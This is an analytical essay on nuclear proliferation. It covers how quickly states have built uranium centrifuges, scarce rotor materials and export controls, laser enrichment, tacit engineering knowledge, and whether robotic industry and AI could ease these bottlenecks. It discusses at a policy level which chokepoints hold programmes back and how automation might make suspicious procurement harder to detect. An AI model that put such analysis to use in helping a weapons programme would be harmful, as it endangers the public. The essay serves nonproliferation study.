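| Libya | 1980s, restarted in the mid-1990s | 2000?, from supplied machines | Small one about 2002?, never run on uranium | Never | Khan network |
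| North Korea | 1990s? | Not public | By 2010 | By 2010? | Designs from the Khan network, parts later made at home |

Iran's and Libya's dates are the most reliable, because inspectors reconstructed both programmes after 2003. North Korea's are the least reliable. It showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges in November 2010, but nobody outside the country knows for certain how long the machines had been there. Montgomery thinks North Korea was making the parts at home by about 2009, and Kemp said in another MIT News interview that he and Joshua Pollack had reached a similar view from open publications. India and Brazil announced successes when it suited them, so the dates of their earlier steps are uncertain.

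The programs in the table also differed in ambition. Urenco, the company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up in 1971 to sell enrichment, had raised the output of a single machine roughly a hundredfold by 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. Kemp's claim that nearly all states could succeed is about machines with outputs at the bottom of that range.

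### The clock depends on the milestone

Iran took 19 years to get from its first blueprints to a complete cascade, and about 20 to produce enriched uranium in quantity. It first enriched to nearly 20 per cent in 2010 and to 60 per cent in 2021, 34 years after the first blueprints. Much of the delay in reaching these higher levels was a choice, because Iran raised its enrichment in steps that followed the state of its negotiations. When Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, by the IAEA's estimate, and no known weapon. Iran's record can support the view that centrifuges are hard to build, because the first cascade took 19 years, or that they are manageable, because the country ended up with thousands of them despite sanctions, close monitoring and repeated sabotage.

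According to Iran Watch's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges*, Iran already had designs and several hundred complete machines by the early 1990s, but it took years to learn to run its first model by the thousand. Even then, more than a fifth of those machines often failed in a year.

Brazil's own programme is a milder case. Its navy had a working centrifuge after about three years, and after eight, in 1987, the president announced that the country could enrich uranium. The eight years fit the American forecasts of seven to nine for a country of its type. Brazil produced quantities useful for reactor fuel about two decades later, once it had a commercial plant, and even then the work was not urgent.

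The column for useful production can be a misleading guide to whether a country is able to build centrifuges. By that column alone, the United States would be among the slowest countries in the world, yet nobody would conclude that Americans could not build one. For decades the country enriched uranium in plants of an older type that it had already paid for, and a later plan to install more than 11,000 American centrifuges in Ohio ran into technical and financial trouble. Acton points out in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that the United States, like France, came to use Urenco's machines under an arrangement that keeps the design secret from the operator.

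Costs also vary with the milestone. Acton estimates that developing enrichment "on a meaningful scale" would cost at least a few hundred million dollars, more than ten times Kemp's figure. The estimates differ because Kemp's $20 million covers one small plant of a proven, simple type, while Acton's includes development and failures. Brazil's experience is consistent with Acton's estimate. Its team began with perhaps 10 to 20 people and grew to between 100 and 150, and José Goldemberg, a former Brazilian science official, put the overall development cost at about $250 million by 2005. A medium-sized government can easily afford that, but few private groups could.

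### Bad management

Hymans notes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that at least half of the weapons projects governments launched after 1970 definitively failed, and most of the others took much longer than expected, even though nuclear hardware and knowledge have spread around the world. This is a problem for Kemp, because projects should be getting faster if the technology keeps getting easier. Hymans blames rulers who meddle in technical work. He argues that they destroy the professional spirit of their scientists and engineers, who stop reporting problems and start protecting themselves. An excerpt in Foreign Policy In Focus' *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen* describes the outcome as "bureaucratic sloth, corruption, and endless blame shifting".

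Reviewers in an ISSF roundtable summarise Hymans's theory as saying that a project can survive an interfering leader if officials work by settled rules, but usually not if power depends on personal loyalty to the ruler. Hymans's model of success is China. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2013) review, Mao Zedong gave the bomb high priority but let a gifted organiser, Nie Rongzhen, run the work, and China tested a device after about half a decade. Yugoslavia, whose programme was poorly organised and lost scientists to the West, never tested one. China is an imperfect example for centrifuges, because its first bomb used uranium enriched by a different process and its programme had early Soviet help.

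Iraq fits the theory better. It started centrifuge work in 1987, and by early 1988 it was having trouble making parts and running test machines, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. It had chosen an old, inefficient American design and soon turned to German firms for help. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who wrote a history of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, writes in *War on the Rocks* that Saddam Hussein's overgrown state set agencies against each other, so scientists spent days in meetings blaming colleagues for delays. Libya was worse off. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s, so there was hardly an organisation left to receive the equipment Libya bought.

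Kemp agrees that running a research programme is the hard part, and names the same two countries. But Kemp expects this problem to hold back a small subset of future weapon-seekers, while Hymans thinks it is typical of the governments most likely to try. Their disagreement is an empirical one about a handful of states and has little to do with centrifuge technology.

Iran has since been the main test case. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, argued that Iran's programme might fail on its own, like others before it. Thirteen years later Iran still had no bomb, but it had mastered enrichment, so the prediction looks wrong about enrichment, even if one counts it as right about the bomb. Hymans also warned that foreign attacks tend to unite scientists and politicians behind a project, which would remove the weakness that slows it.

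### When help slows a programme down

Montgomery argues that help from the Khan network often slowed countries down, even though foreign help ought to save time by letting a country skip design stages and learn from others' mistakes. The analysts at Union Carbide thought that knowledge of American work alone would save two or three years.

Pakistan had been working towards a simple centrifuge when Khan arrived with plans stolen from Urenco. The plans were incomplete, partly wrong, and did not explain the designers' choices. The design was also more complicated, and Urenco had abandoned it before the theft. Pakistan dropped the simpler machine and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to suit the new one. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the new machine took six years to complete, three times the average for simple home-grown centrifuges. Khan then passed the same difficulties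 on to Iran and Libya. Iran realised that the design was poor but could not test a machine based on its replacement until 2009.

The comparison of six years with two doesn't establish that help caused the delay, because nobody knows how Pakistan's original project would have turned out. The Pakistani machine was more ambitious, so some of the extra time went into better performance. Montgomery also acknowledges that countries that ask for help are often the least able to use it, and such countries would have been slower than average anyway. The claim that Khan's plans diverted Pakistan from an easier path is well supported, but the estimate that this added four years is a guess.

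North Korea received help from the same network and did better than Libya. It chose the better of Pakistan's two designs and quickly moved to making the parts itself. The contrast suggests that outside help is worth little unless the recipient goes on to master the technology instead of only collecting parts.

Buying from the network also made programmes easier to detect and sabotage. All the customers used similar parts, so governments that recognised the parts could trace the programmes. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they followed components from the factory to the ship carrying them. Knowledge of the design later helped saboteurs attack Iran's centrifuges.

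A robotic factory that made centrifuge parts to order for a customer who did not understand them would put that customer in Libya's position. Help from an AI that could also find out why a centrifuge had failed would be closer to hiring the designers than to buying their drawings. A country that could make everything at home, without importing the materials, would leave far less of a trail abroad than Khan's customers did.

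### Who gets counted

Kemp and Hymans both reason from lists of countries, and each list has a bias that favours its author.

All twenty countries on Kemp's list built centrifuges. A government that made a small attempt, failed and quietly stopped would probably have left no trace, so an average over known programmes makes the task look quicker than it is. Most of the early entrants were also rich or technically strong, like West Germany, Japan and Sweden. To extend the finding to "nearly all states", Kemp has to assume that much poorer countries can now do what those countries could do in the 1960s. That is plausible, since machine tools and computers have improved enormously. But Cuba and Egypt, the analysts' examples of non-industrial countries in 1960, never built a centrifuge industry, and the list doesn't show whether they could have.

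The number of countries that succeeded depends on whether success means building a centrifuge or running an enrichment plant. Acton finds only fourteen countries operating enrichment plants, including the United States and France, which use Urenco machines. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea use technology that came illicitly from Urenco, and Acton thinks the same may be true of Brazil and India. If so, two of the better examples of developing countries building their own centrifuges are doubtful. Kemp's larger total must include countries that built centrifuges but went no further, as Italy and Sweden did. Their success is good evidence that they could make a centrifuge, but much weaker evidence that they could run a plant.

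Hymans's list covers weapons projects, including several that relied mainly on plutonium, and it is biased in the other direction. By 1970 many of the most capable countries either had the bomb or had decided against it, and those that tried later were more often poor, isolated or badly governed. A falling success rate may show only that worse-run states were trying. Several projects also ended for reasons unrelated to management. In 2014 Jenkins counted nine countries known or suspected to have worked secretly on nuclear weapons after joining the NPT. Seven of them stopped well short of a weapon, either by their own choice or because others persuaded them.

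Iraq's record is ambiguous for the same reason. Its centrifuge programme lasted about four years before the Gulf War of 1991 ended it. Several countries that later succeeded also needed more than four years, including Pakistan, which had not finished its machine by then. Iraq was certainly doing badly, and Braut-Hegghammer's account makes it hard to believe that it was close to a working plant, but we can't infer from the dates alone that it would have failed with more time. Libya is a clearer failure because it had far longer and a supplier who sold it nearly everything.

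With those corrections, a narrower version of Kemp's central claim holds. Since about the 1970s, a state with competent engineers and a government that leaves them alone has been able to build a basic centrifuge in a few years. A plant that makes weapon material takes several years more, and the evidence does not support extending the claim to nearly every state. Hymans is right that many of the states that most want the bomb are bad at large projects, though a list of failed weapons projects exaggerates how much of the trouble was technical.

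### The room left for robots

If this is roughly correct, a competent state such as Sweden, Brazil or Australia could make a centrifuge without robots. If its first machine would take two years by hand, even instant manufacturing would save only those two years. Larger savings would have to come between the first machine and a full plant, the stage when Iran struggled to make thousands of centrifuges that lasted.

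Automated factories would help most with scale. A country limited to basic centrifuges needs many times more of them than Urenco would for the same output, which has always been a reason to want a better design. With cheap robot labour, needing a hundred simple machines instead of one good one would matter much less, as long as the simple ones were reliable and the materials were available. Controls would then lose some of their value, because the benefit Kemp still grants them is mainly that they hold back high-performance centrifuges.

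The number of people needed would also fall, though Kemp's plant needs only a few dozen. That is few for a government but a serious obstacle for a company or a clandestine group, partly because of the wages but mostly because each person must have rare skills, agree to the work and keep quiet about it.

Robots and AI might reduce the damage from the kind of mismanagement Hymans describes. Robots do not emigrate, form factions or hide their mistakes out of fear for their families, and an AI able to manage the project would remove the need for many of the people whose morale a ruler can ruin. A leader who changes the plan every year and punishes bad news could still waste a robotic workforce. If AI could manage the project, the biggest change would come in states like Gaddafi's Libya, which had the money, the blueprints and many of the parts, but no organisation able to put them together.

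## Would scarce rotor materials still hold back a programme?

A robot that can make a rotor still needs a suitable material, and few are good enough. Each piece of a spinning tube's wall would fly off in a straight line if the rest of the wall did not hold it in. The highest safe speed rises with the square root of the material's strength relative to its density, so a material four times as strong for its weight can spin twice as fast. Thickening the wall does not help, because it adds mass in proportion to strength. Faster rotors separate isotopes better, so a plant needs fewer machines.

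For this reason, public export control lists include high-strength aluminium, maraging steel (a family of exceptionally strong steels) and carbon fibre (used in light, stiff composites). All three also have civilian uses, such as in aircraft. Even when controls don't stop a centrifuge programme, they can leave it with weaker machines, delay it, or force it to place orders that foreign governments may notice.

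### What Iran made its rotors from

Iran has used all three materials. The table gives figures from Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) for the models Iran had installed in large numbers in May 2025, shortly before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. Output is in separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort.

| Model | First tested with uranium | Main rotor materials | Output per machine per year | Number installed |
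|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | Late 1990s | Aluminium and maraging steel | About 0.8 | 7,260 |
| IR-2m | 2009 | Maraging steel and carbon fibre | 4–5 | 7,060 |
| IR-4 | 2009 | Carbon fibre | 4–5 | 4,321 |
| IR-6 | 2013 | Carbon fibre | 6–10 | 3,256 |

On the lower estimates, the IR-1s made up a third of the machines but only about 8 per cent of the capacity. Iran would have needed nearly 90,000 IR-1s to match the capacity of its 22,000 mixed machines. Materials explain only part of that gap, because the later designs were better in other ways too. The counts cover only declared sites, and Iran has not let inspectors monitor its centrifuge production since early 2021.

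Outside analysts have twice suspected that a shortage of maraging steel was holding Iran back. The first time was in 2011, when the IR-1 was the only centrifuge Iran was mass-producing. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) cited experts close to the IAEA who said that sanctions had left Iran short of the steel for one part of the machine, "sharply limiting" how many it could make. Iran then had about 8,000 centrifuges installed at its main plant. Three years later, according to Jenkins, it had 19,000 nationwide. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but a shortage that severe can't have lasted long.

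The second case concerned the IR-2m. Iran had about 1,000 of these before its 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers and then made none for years, which led to speculation that it lacked the maraging steel. Burkhard and Albright, in *Further Indications of Iran’s Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel*, later found hints that this was changing. One was a Farsi translation of a Western textbook on the steel, although the book apparently does not explain how to make it. They could not tell whether Iran had learned to produce the steel or had found a seller willing to ignore sanctions. By 2025 Iran had seven times as many IR-2m machines as before the deal, so it must have found a way to get the steel.

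More is publicly known about Iran's purchases of carbon fibre. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, Iranian buyers arranged an illegal shipment of American fibre in May 2009, which authorities in a transit country seized. The same buyers negotiated for more than five tons in 2013. Missile makers also use carbon fibre, and it is seldom clear from an order which programme the fibre is for.

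There was less doubt in 2016, because the buyer was Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. Albright and Stricker (2016), in *Iranian Atomic Energy Organization Attempted Carbon Fiber Procurement*, reported that the organisation tried to buy tons of controlled carbon fibre, and that both the supplier and its government refused. They calculated that it already had enough fibre to replace its existing advanced rotors for several years, so they suspected it wanted a stockpile for a rapid expansion.

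Iran had by then opened a carbon fibre factory with a stated output of 150 tonnes a year. Yet Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its nuclear organisation, confirmed the refusal and said that Iran would set its own fibre aside whenever foreigners agreed to sell (Sepahvand, 2017, *Iran says denied carbon fiber for nuclear facilities*). Salehi may have been bargaining, but the remark suggests that the Iranian fibre was worse or more expensive than imported fibre.

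A decade after it opened, the factory had not ended Iran's dependence on foreign suppliers either. In May 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on six people and 12 entities over Iran's efforts to make missile materials at home (Omar, 2025, *US sanctions target Iran-China network behind missile program*). The targets included Chinese suppliers of carbon fibre materials, so Iran still needed foreign help even to develop its own production.

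### North Korea's missing purchases

North Korea's case is less clear. *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (Heinonen, 2020), by a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, reviews the country's known purchases. Orders from around 2002 and 2003 could have supplied 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges of the better Pakistani design, and later ones could have supplied several thousand more. That design needs maraging steel for its rotors, but there is no evidence that North Korea bought any.

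North Korea may have made the steel itself. Kemp and Pollack searched North Korean journals, research reports and patents for signs of this, such as the conversion of a steel mill to produce an ultra-strong grade. They chose which factories to study by tracking where the country's leaders travelled and which workers received official honours. Kemp told MIT News that North Korea could carry out a few critical industrial activities on a large scale, while other findings showed only laboratory success. Domestic production would explain the absence of recorded purchases, but so would successful smuggling.

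If North Korea does make its own steel, foreign governments lose a way to monitor its programme as well as a way to delay it. American intelligence had relied largely on counting what the country imported. In 2013, the Portland Press Herald reported Pollack's warning that outsiders could not catch North Korea buying goods it no longer needed to import.

### Does a basic centrifuge need controlled materials at all?

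Kemp argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without "access to export-controllable materials".

Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, disagree. They doubt that a developing state could build large numbers of even simple centrifuges without foreign goods, and they think few would want to. Any centrifuge plant is difficult to build and run, so they think a government would sensibly choose a somewhat better design that produces more for the same effort. That design would again require foreign goods. They note that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that pursued or obtained nuclear weapons over fifty years relied heavily on foreign supplies.

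That record is stronger evidence of what governments do than of what they could do. Countries often buy things they could make, and Albright and colleagues expect even newly industrialised states such as South Korea and Turkey to buy abroad to get better quality and save time and money. Iran and North Korea also worked from the Khan network's designs, which happened to need maraging steel. A state that designed its own centrifuge and expected an embargo might choose a different material. So Kemp is probably right that the materials are not an absolute barrier for a capable state, though Albright and colleagues better describe how programmes have behaved.

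Cheap robot labour would weaken half of the case against Kemp, because a government could more easily accept large numbers of poor machines to avoid ordering anything suspicious. It would still have to get them all running together, in a bigger building that used more electricity.

### Making the part and making the feedstock

A general-purpose factory can switch from one metal part to another by changing tools and instructions, but it still needs a supply of the metal. Steelworks and carbon fibre plants use equipment built around a particular process, and a robot's ability to cut any shape from a steel bar does not help to produce the bar. Burkhard and Albright describe making maraging steel as a difficult process that many countries have not mastered, particularly at the quality that advanced centrifuges require.

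Cheap robot labour also matters less here than in a machine shop, because plants of this kind already employ few workers for their size. Robots could build the plant faster. AI could help more by working out why a batch was bad and what to change, although someone must still make and test each new batch.

A factory network with high closure, meaning that it can make a large share of what it needs, might still not make these materials. A growing network will first make what it uses in bulk, mostly ordinary steel, aluminium and copper. Carbon fibre has a fair chance of being included because drones, wind turbines and light robot arms all use it. Maraging steel is less likely because it is a niche product that engineers can often do without. A network that made 96 per cent of what it needed could still buy both materials as part of the other 4 per cent.

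On the other hand, an industry that already makes dozens of special alloys could add another quite easily, even though a country's first speciality steel is hard to make. But industries this broad are found in large economies such as the United States and China, which can already make all the rotor materials. A firm or small state with a few robotic factories would still have to buy them.

The countries in between could gain most. Iran had engineers, money and a strong motive, but its attempts at self-supply were slow and incomplete. If AI could design and troubleshoot a materials plant, a similar government might finish in a few years what Iran had not finished in ten. This is a guess, since nobody has yet shown an AI bringing an unfamiliar speciality materials plant up to the required quality.

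### More buyers, weaker warnings

Even where a programme still has to buy scarce materials, automated industry could make those purchases less revealing. An order for carbon fibre is alarming only if few innocent customers place similar orders. In 2009 two diplomats said that Iran's national car company planned to buy large quantities of the fibre, according to OODA Loop (2009), but the company's chief executive denied this. If carmakers everywhere had been buying it in bulk, the reported plan might not have attracted notice.

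Suppose officials review 1,000 unusual orders a year and five of them, or one in 200, are for centrifuges. If civilian orders grow tenfold and the secret programmes buy no more than before, the share falls to about one in 2,000. These numbers are invented, but a fast-growing robotic industry would reduce the share in the same way for any material it used heavily. The number of sellers would also rise. Albright and colleagues expected in 2013 that the most troublesome future suppliers would be in developing countries with few export controls.

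False alarms are harmful too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American government presented Iraq's orders for high-strength aluminium tubes as evidence of a centrifuge programme. Investigators who searched the country afterwards concluded that the best explanation for the tubes was a rocket programme.

Officials can also judge orders together. Albright and colleagues recommend watch lists, which let governments spot a suspicious combination of goods going to one country. A maker of wind turbines has good reason to buy carbon fibre but little reason to buy the other things on a centrifuge builder's list. Rising demand for one material would therefore weaken this method less than it weakens the warning from a single order. The method would fail if a programme could make everything except its fibre, because the fibre would be all it needed to order.

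### Iran's missiles in 2026

Iran's missile industry shows that a country can have its own factories and still depend on imported inputs. In April 2026, after heavy American strikes, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that Iran could no longer build missiles. By November, a Western official estimated its output at up to 50 ballistic missiles a month, about half the pre-war rate. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) attributes this to parts Iran stockpiled before the war and goods it still buys abroad, including carbon fibre, chemicals, sensors and machine tools. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects Iran to need foreign supplies ranging from raw materials to advanced manufacturing equipment (*Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution*).

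The comparison is only partly reassuring about centrifuges. An army uses up its missiles, so the factories need a constant supply of materials, and a blockade limits production once the stockpile runs down. A centrifuge can run for years, so one good stockpile of rotor material could equip a whole plant and keep it in spares. This is why the attempted purchase of 2016 worried Albright and Stricker. Embargoes are more effective when a programme has to start again. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an assessment by Albright's institute that the strikes of June 2025 knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and severely damaged Iran's ability to make more. Replacing them would take rotor material for thousands of machines at once.

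### Enrichment without rotors

Laser enrichment would avoid the problem because it has no rotor. In the leading process, SILEX, a precisely tuned infrared laser shines on uranium in gas form and affects the molecules containing uranium-235 slightly more than the rest. Other equipment can then draw off gas that is a little richer in that isotope, and the plant repeats the step until the uranium is rich enough.

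Developers have worked on SILEX for decades, but no commercial plant is running yet. American regulators licensed one in North Carolina in 2012, but low uranium prices stalled it. More than three years later, the company behind it, GE Hitachi, had still not decided whether to build, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. The present developer, Global Laser Enrichment, completed a large-scale demonstration in 2025 and has applied for a licence for a plant in Kentucky. It aims to start commercial operation by 2030. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the planned capacity as up to 6 million separative work units a year, compared with about 4.8 million for all existing American enrichment.

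Laser enrichment would appeal to a weapons programme because the plant would be smaller, use less electricity and might need fewer stages. The scarce items would be high-powered lasers, precision optics and people who know how to make them work together. CSIS's *SILEX* contrasts lasers and optics, which have many civilian buyers, with maraging steel and carbon fibre rotors, which governments control tightly. Robotic factories would add to the civilian demand, since they use powerful lasers to cut and weld metal. But enrichment needs different lasers from those used in industrial cutting, and NTI expects that getting suitable ones would remain a significant barrier for many states.

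Albright and colleagues found in 2013 that specialists disagreed widely about whether developing countries could build a laser plant. The 2025 demonstration showed that the process works on a large scale for a company with decades of experience and access to the classified engineering details, but not how quickly anyone else could work those details out. An AI good at experimental physics might shorten the search considerably, and a state could then find it easier to get the lasers unnoticed than it ever was to get the steel.

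## Can AI replace the hands-on know-how of centrifuge engineers?

A programme can have good drawings and the right metal and still produce centrifuges that break. Such a programme often lacks tacit knowledge, or skill learned by practice. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in the mid-twentieth century and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, few people who can ride a bicycle could write instructions that would let someone else do it at the first attempt.

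If AI could supply this kind of skill, a country or firm could do without experienced centrifuge engineers. Otherwise, a robotic factory could produce many parts that nobody can turn into a working plant.

### Lasers and bombs

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser, which other scientists had already built and described in print. Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he spoke to had managed it from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser or talked at length with someone who had built one. The original builders didn't know exactly which of their habits mattered, so they couldn't write them down.

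*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) describes a similar problem with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator developed at Berkeley. The Berkeley group published many papers on it, but builders elsewhere often failed until they hired one of the group's former students.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 study, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They asked whether published physics and a detailed diagram would be enough to build a bomb. To find out, they studied the history of Los Alamos and later weapons programmes, and interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories.

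The first plan for Los Alamos, drawn up in 1942, called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. The physicists had understood the principles of the bomb from the start, but they had badly underestimated how much engineering it would take.

By the 1980s American nuclear weapon designers had simulation programs with up to a million lines of code and the fastest computers in the world, yet they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still depended on judgement. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. New designers took about five years to become useful and up to ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put what designers knew into a classified textbook and failed.

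The record of other countries is harder to interpret. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. They also had to build a plutonium industry, so the four years reflect more than missing skill. Britain took five years, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. If personal contact were decisive, Britain should have been faster than a Soviet team that had only documents.

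MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge other weaknesses in their evidence. Some of the testimony they use was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, and stressing human judgement helped that campaign. The first tests outside the United States also all seem to have worked, which is hard to explain if local skill is as important as their theory holds. Dennis sensibly concludes that missing tacit knowledge rarely stops a determined programme but makes it slower, costlier and more prone to early failure.

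The 1995 study's boldest claim is that skill dies out if nobody uses it. After a pause of perhaps two generations, the textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a nuclear weapon would have to reinvent much of the craft. This was mostly inference at the time, but it gained some support in the 2000s, when American engineers struggled to remake a warhead material that a government plant had last produced in the 1980s. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process existed and almost all the experienced staff had left. The engineers eventually succeeded, behind schedule and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

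### Making centrifuges and running them

Centrifuge engineers' skills should be easier to rebuild than weapon designers' skills, because engineers can run a centrifuge every day and take measurements as it spins, while a nuclear test is over in an instant, destroys the nearest instruments and is too expensive to repeat often. This fits Kemp's finding that countries developing their own simple centrifuges took about two years on average.

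A centrifuge programme needs several skills, and having one doesn't guarantee the others. A gifted technician may be able to build one good machine but not a thousand equally good ones. Keeping a cascade running is another separate skill, and the American and French operators of Urenco's machines do it without knowing the design. Iran, by contrast, received components for about 500 centrifuges from the Khan network from 1994 onwards, but did not test a complete cascade until 2006.

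Urenco's centrifuges commonly run for decades, but Iran's early machines often failed at a rate of more than 20% a year. Even at 20%, a plant with 7,000 centrifuges loses about four a day, and only a third of the original machines are still running after five years.

This failure rate is an imperfect measure of Iranian skill. The design was poor and foreign saboteurs were attacking the machines, so experienced engineers would have had trouble too. Iran still produced enriched uranium by the tonne because it kept making replacements. Greater skill makes a plant cheaper and more productive, but a country that can make enough spare machines can manage with less skill.

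Pakistan had stolen centrifuge drawings and the help of A. Q. Khan, who had worked in the Netherlands for a firm that did research for Urenco. There he had translated technical documents, seen some of the work and learned who the suppliers were. But he was a metallurgist, not a centrifuge designer. Since the drawings didn't explain the designers' choices, Pakistan's engineers had to work out for themselves which details mattered.

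Libya later bought drawings and parts without recruiting people who understood them. Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used the equipment, and points out that Gaddafi had already bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), a newspaper summary of their research, that Iraq was one of the most successful buyers of key equipment but still needed time to learn to operate it. The Americans had acquired the know-how more directly in 1958 by hiring Zippe himself.

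These cases suggest that people have know-how that documents and equipment don't provide. The cases can't show how much that know-how mattered, because Pakistan also had more engineers than Libya and a stronger reason to persist.

### Which parts of the skill could AI supply?

In a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorted tacit knowledge by why it remains unwritten. Experts could explain some of it but keep it secret, or don't realise that anyone needs to be told. Some is bodily, like balancing on a bicycle. The rest comes only from living in a society, like knowing how cyclists and drivers in a particular city expect each other to behave. Collins saw no barrier in principle to machines acquiring the first two kinds, and had doubts only about the social kind. Little of what a centrifuge engineer knows seems to be social in this sense, so the obstacles for AI are mainly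 practical.

AI is strongest on written knowledge. It can find scattered papers, translate them and identify where they conflict. This would have helped Pakistan, whose stolen plans were incomplete and partly wrong. But a lack of written knowledge was already the smallest obstacle. Basic centrifuge physics has been public for decades, and the details that distinguish a good machine from a bad one are mostly state or company secrets. An AI that has never seen those details would need experiments to work them out.

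AI could help most with diagnosis. Montgomery argues that complex technology is hard to adopt because mistakes are easy to make and difficult to diagnose. Software is good at finding patterns in sensor data, and *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, mentions predictive maintenance at nuclear power stations as a benefit of advanced AI. However, such software usually learns from years of records on similar equipment, which a new centrifuge programme does not have. The programme would need an AI that can reason from general engineering knowledge, as a good engineer from another industry would, and then test its guesses. But the weapon designers warned MacKenzie and Spinardi that several different models can fit the same measurements, and that the wrong ones may be exposed only when conditions change.

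MacKenzie and Spinardi found that computer-controlled machine tools had reduced the need for skilled machinists but had not eliminated it. Robots are now learning some of the dexterous work that only people could once do, though mostly on ordinary products.

Quality control involves both measurement and judgement. In one step of making an American warhead, engineers tried several instruments and found none as good as the human eye at telling when a surface was ready. Cameras and image-recognition software have since improved enormously, so a robotic inspector could probably do that job today. Knowing which flaws matter is harder. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory assessed 150 to 200 reports a month for each type of weapon, describing parts with nicks, scratches and other small defects. They decided case by case which parts were good enough to use. An AI could learn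 to make such decisions, but only from examples in which someone already knew whether the part was good enough or had waited to see whether it failed.

AI might also replace some of the organisation. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb design, asked for 70 people to start the first weapons laboratory, but he turned out to need many times that number, in dozens of specialities. A group of AI agents could cover all those specialities and share everything they learned, which human departments rarely do. But somebody would still have to give them machines and materials and allow them to fail, and bad governments have often been reluctant to allow failure.

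### Allison and Herzog against Montgomery

Specialists disagree about how much missing knowledge matters. European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly* (2024) asserts that AI could help people who now lack the knowledge to produce fissile material acquire the capability. The nuclear security experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum thought that a malicious actor's main bottleneck was access to nuclear material, not knowledge. But their workshops were about people who might steal material or sabotage a plant. A government that intends to produce its own material needs know-how, among other things, to do so.

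The fullest exchange on the question took place in 2025. Montgomery published an essay in September, and Allison and Herzog published an article disputing it about two weeks later.

Montgomery expects new technologies to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. To benefit from one, a country needs what he calls absorption capacity: money, equipment, mature organisations, and the ability to focus and experiment. Countries that ask for help often have little of it. He also expects governments to respond to any new danger with better controls and monitoring, as they did after earlier surprises. He discusses AI mainly as a tool for finding secret programmes, though he mentions that it could speed up the prototyping of centrifuge parts.

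Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from the hardware in Montgomery's cases. Companies train general-purpose models on all of science because broadly capable models sell, so a model sold for drug discovery may also be good at nuclear engineering, even if no one intended it. Because businesses everywhere use these models, most states will already have people who know how to work with them. Allison and Herzog think the best systems may rival entire weapon design teams within a few years, partly by making tacit knowledge easier to transfer. They draw an analogy to Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the country's military drone operations.

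The analogy with drone racers supports their argument less than they suppose. Drone racers had spent years flying, crashing and repairing real drones, which is how people acquire tacit knowledge. Dennis similarly describes how many young physicists in the United States of the 1930s had learned electronics by building amateur radios and brought that skill to the Manhattan Project. Both examples show that a widespread hobby can prepare people for military work, but not that talking to an AI can replace the practice.

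Allison and Herzog's simulation doesn't settle whether AI can replace hands-on know-how either, because they assume a rate at which proliferators' tools improve. The tools initially double in power every 36, 25 or 7 months, depending on how fast AI advances. The expected number of undetected attempts at a nuclear weapon over ten years is 0.17, 0.26 or 0.40, respectively.

These results follow almost directly from the assumptions. In the basic model, proliferators make an average of one attempt every twenty years. Detectors catch nearly every attempt while they are ahead, but only about one in ten once they are well behind. Each year in which proliferators lead therefore adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to the total. In the fastest case, proliferators take the lead after about 13 months, which leaves 8.9 years, and 8.9 × 0.045 is 0.40. The seven-month doubling time comes from measurements of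 AI capabilities, and nobody has shown that doubling those capabilities makes a government twice as good at building or hiding a centrifuge plant. Allison and Herzog do cap the growth of proliferators' tools, because materials and production capacity would limit even a superintelligent designer.

Montgomery's position also has a gap, because the failures he describes are mostly those of countries that received objects and documents, such as second-hand centrifuges and blueprints, which engineers can't question. An AI that can watch an engineer's work, explain what went wrong and suggest another attempt is more like the visiting experts in Collins's study, whose visits got the lasers working. Such an AI could supply part of the absorption capacity whose absence Montgomery treats as the obstacle.

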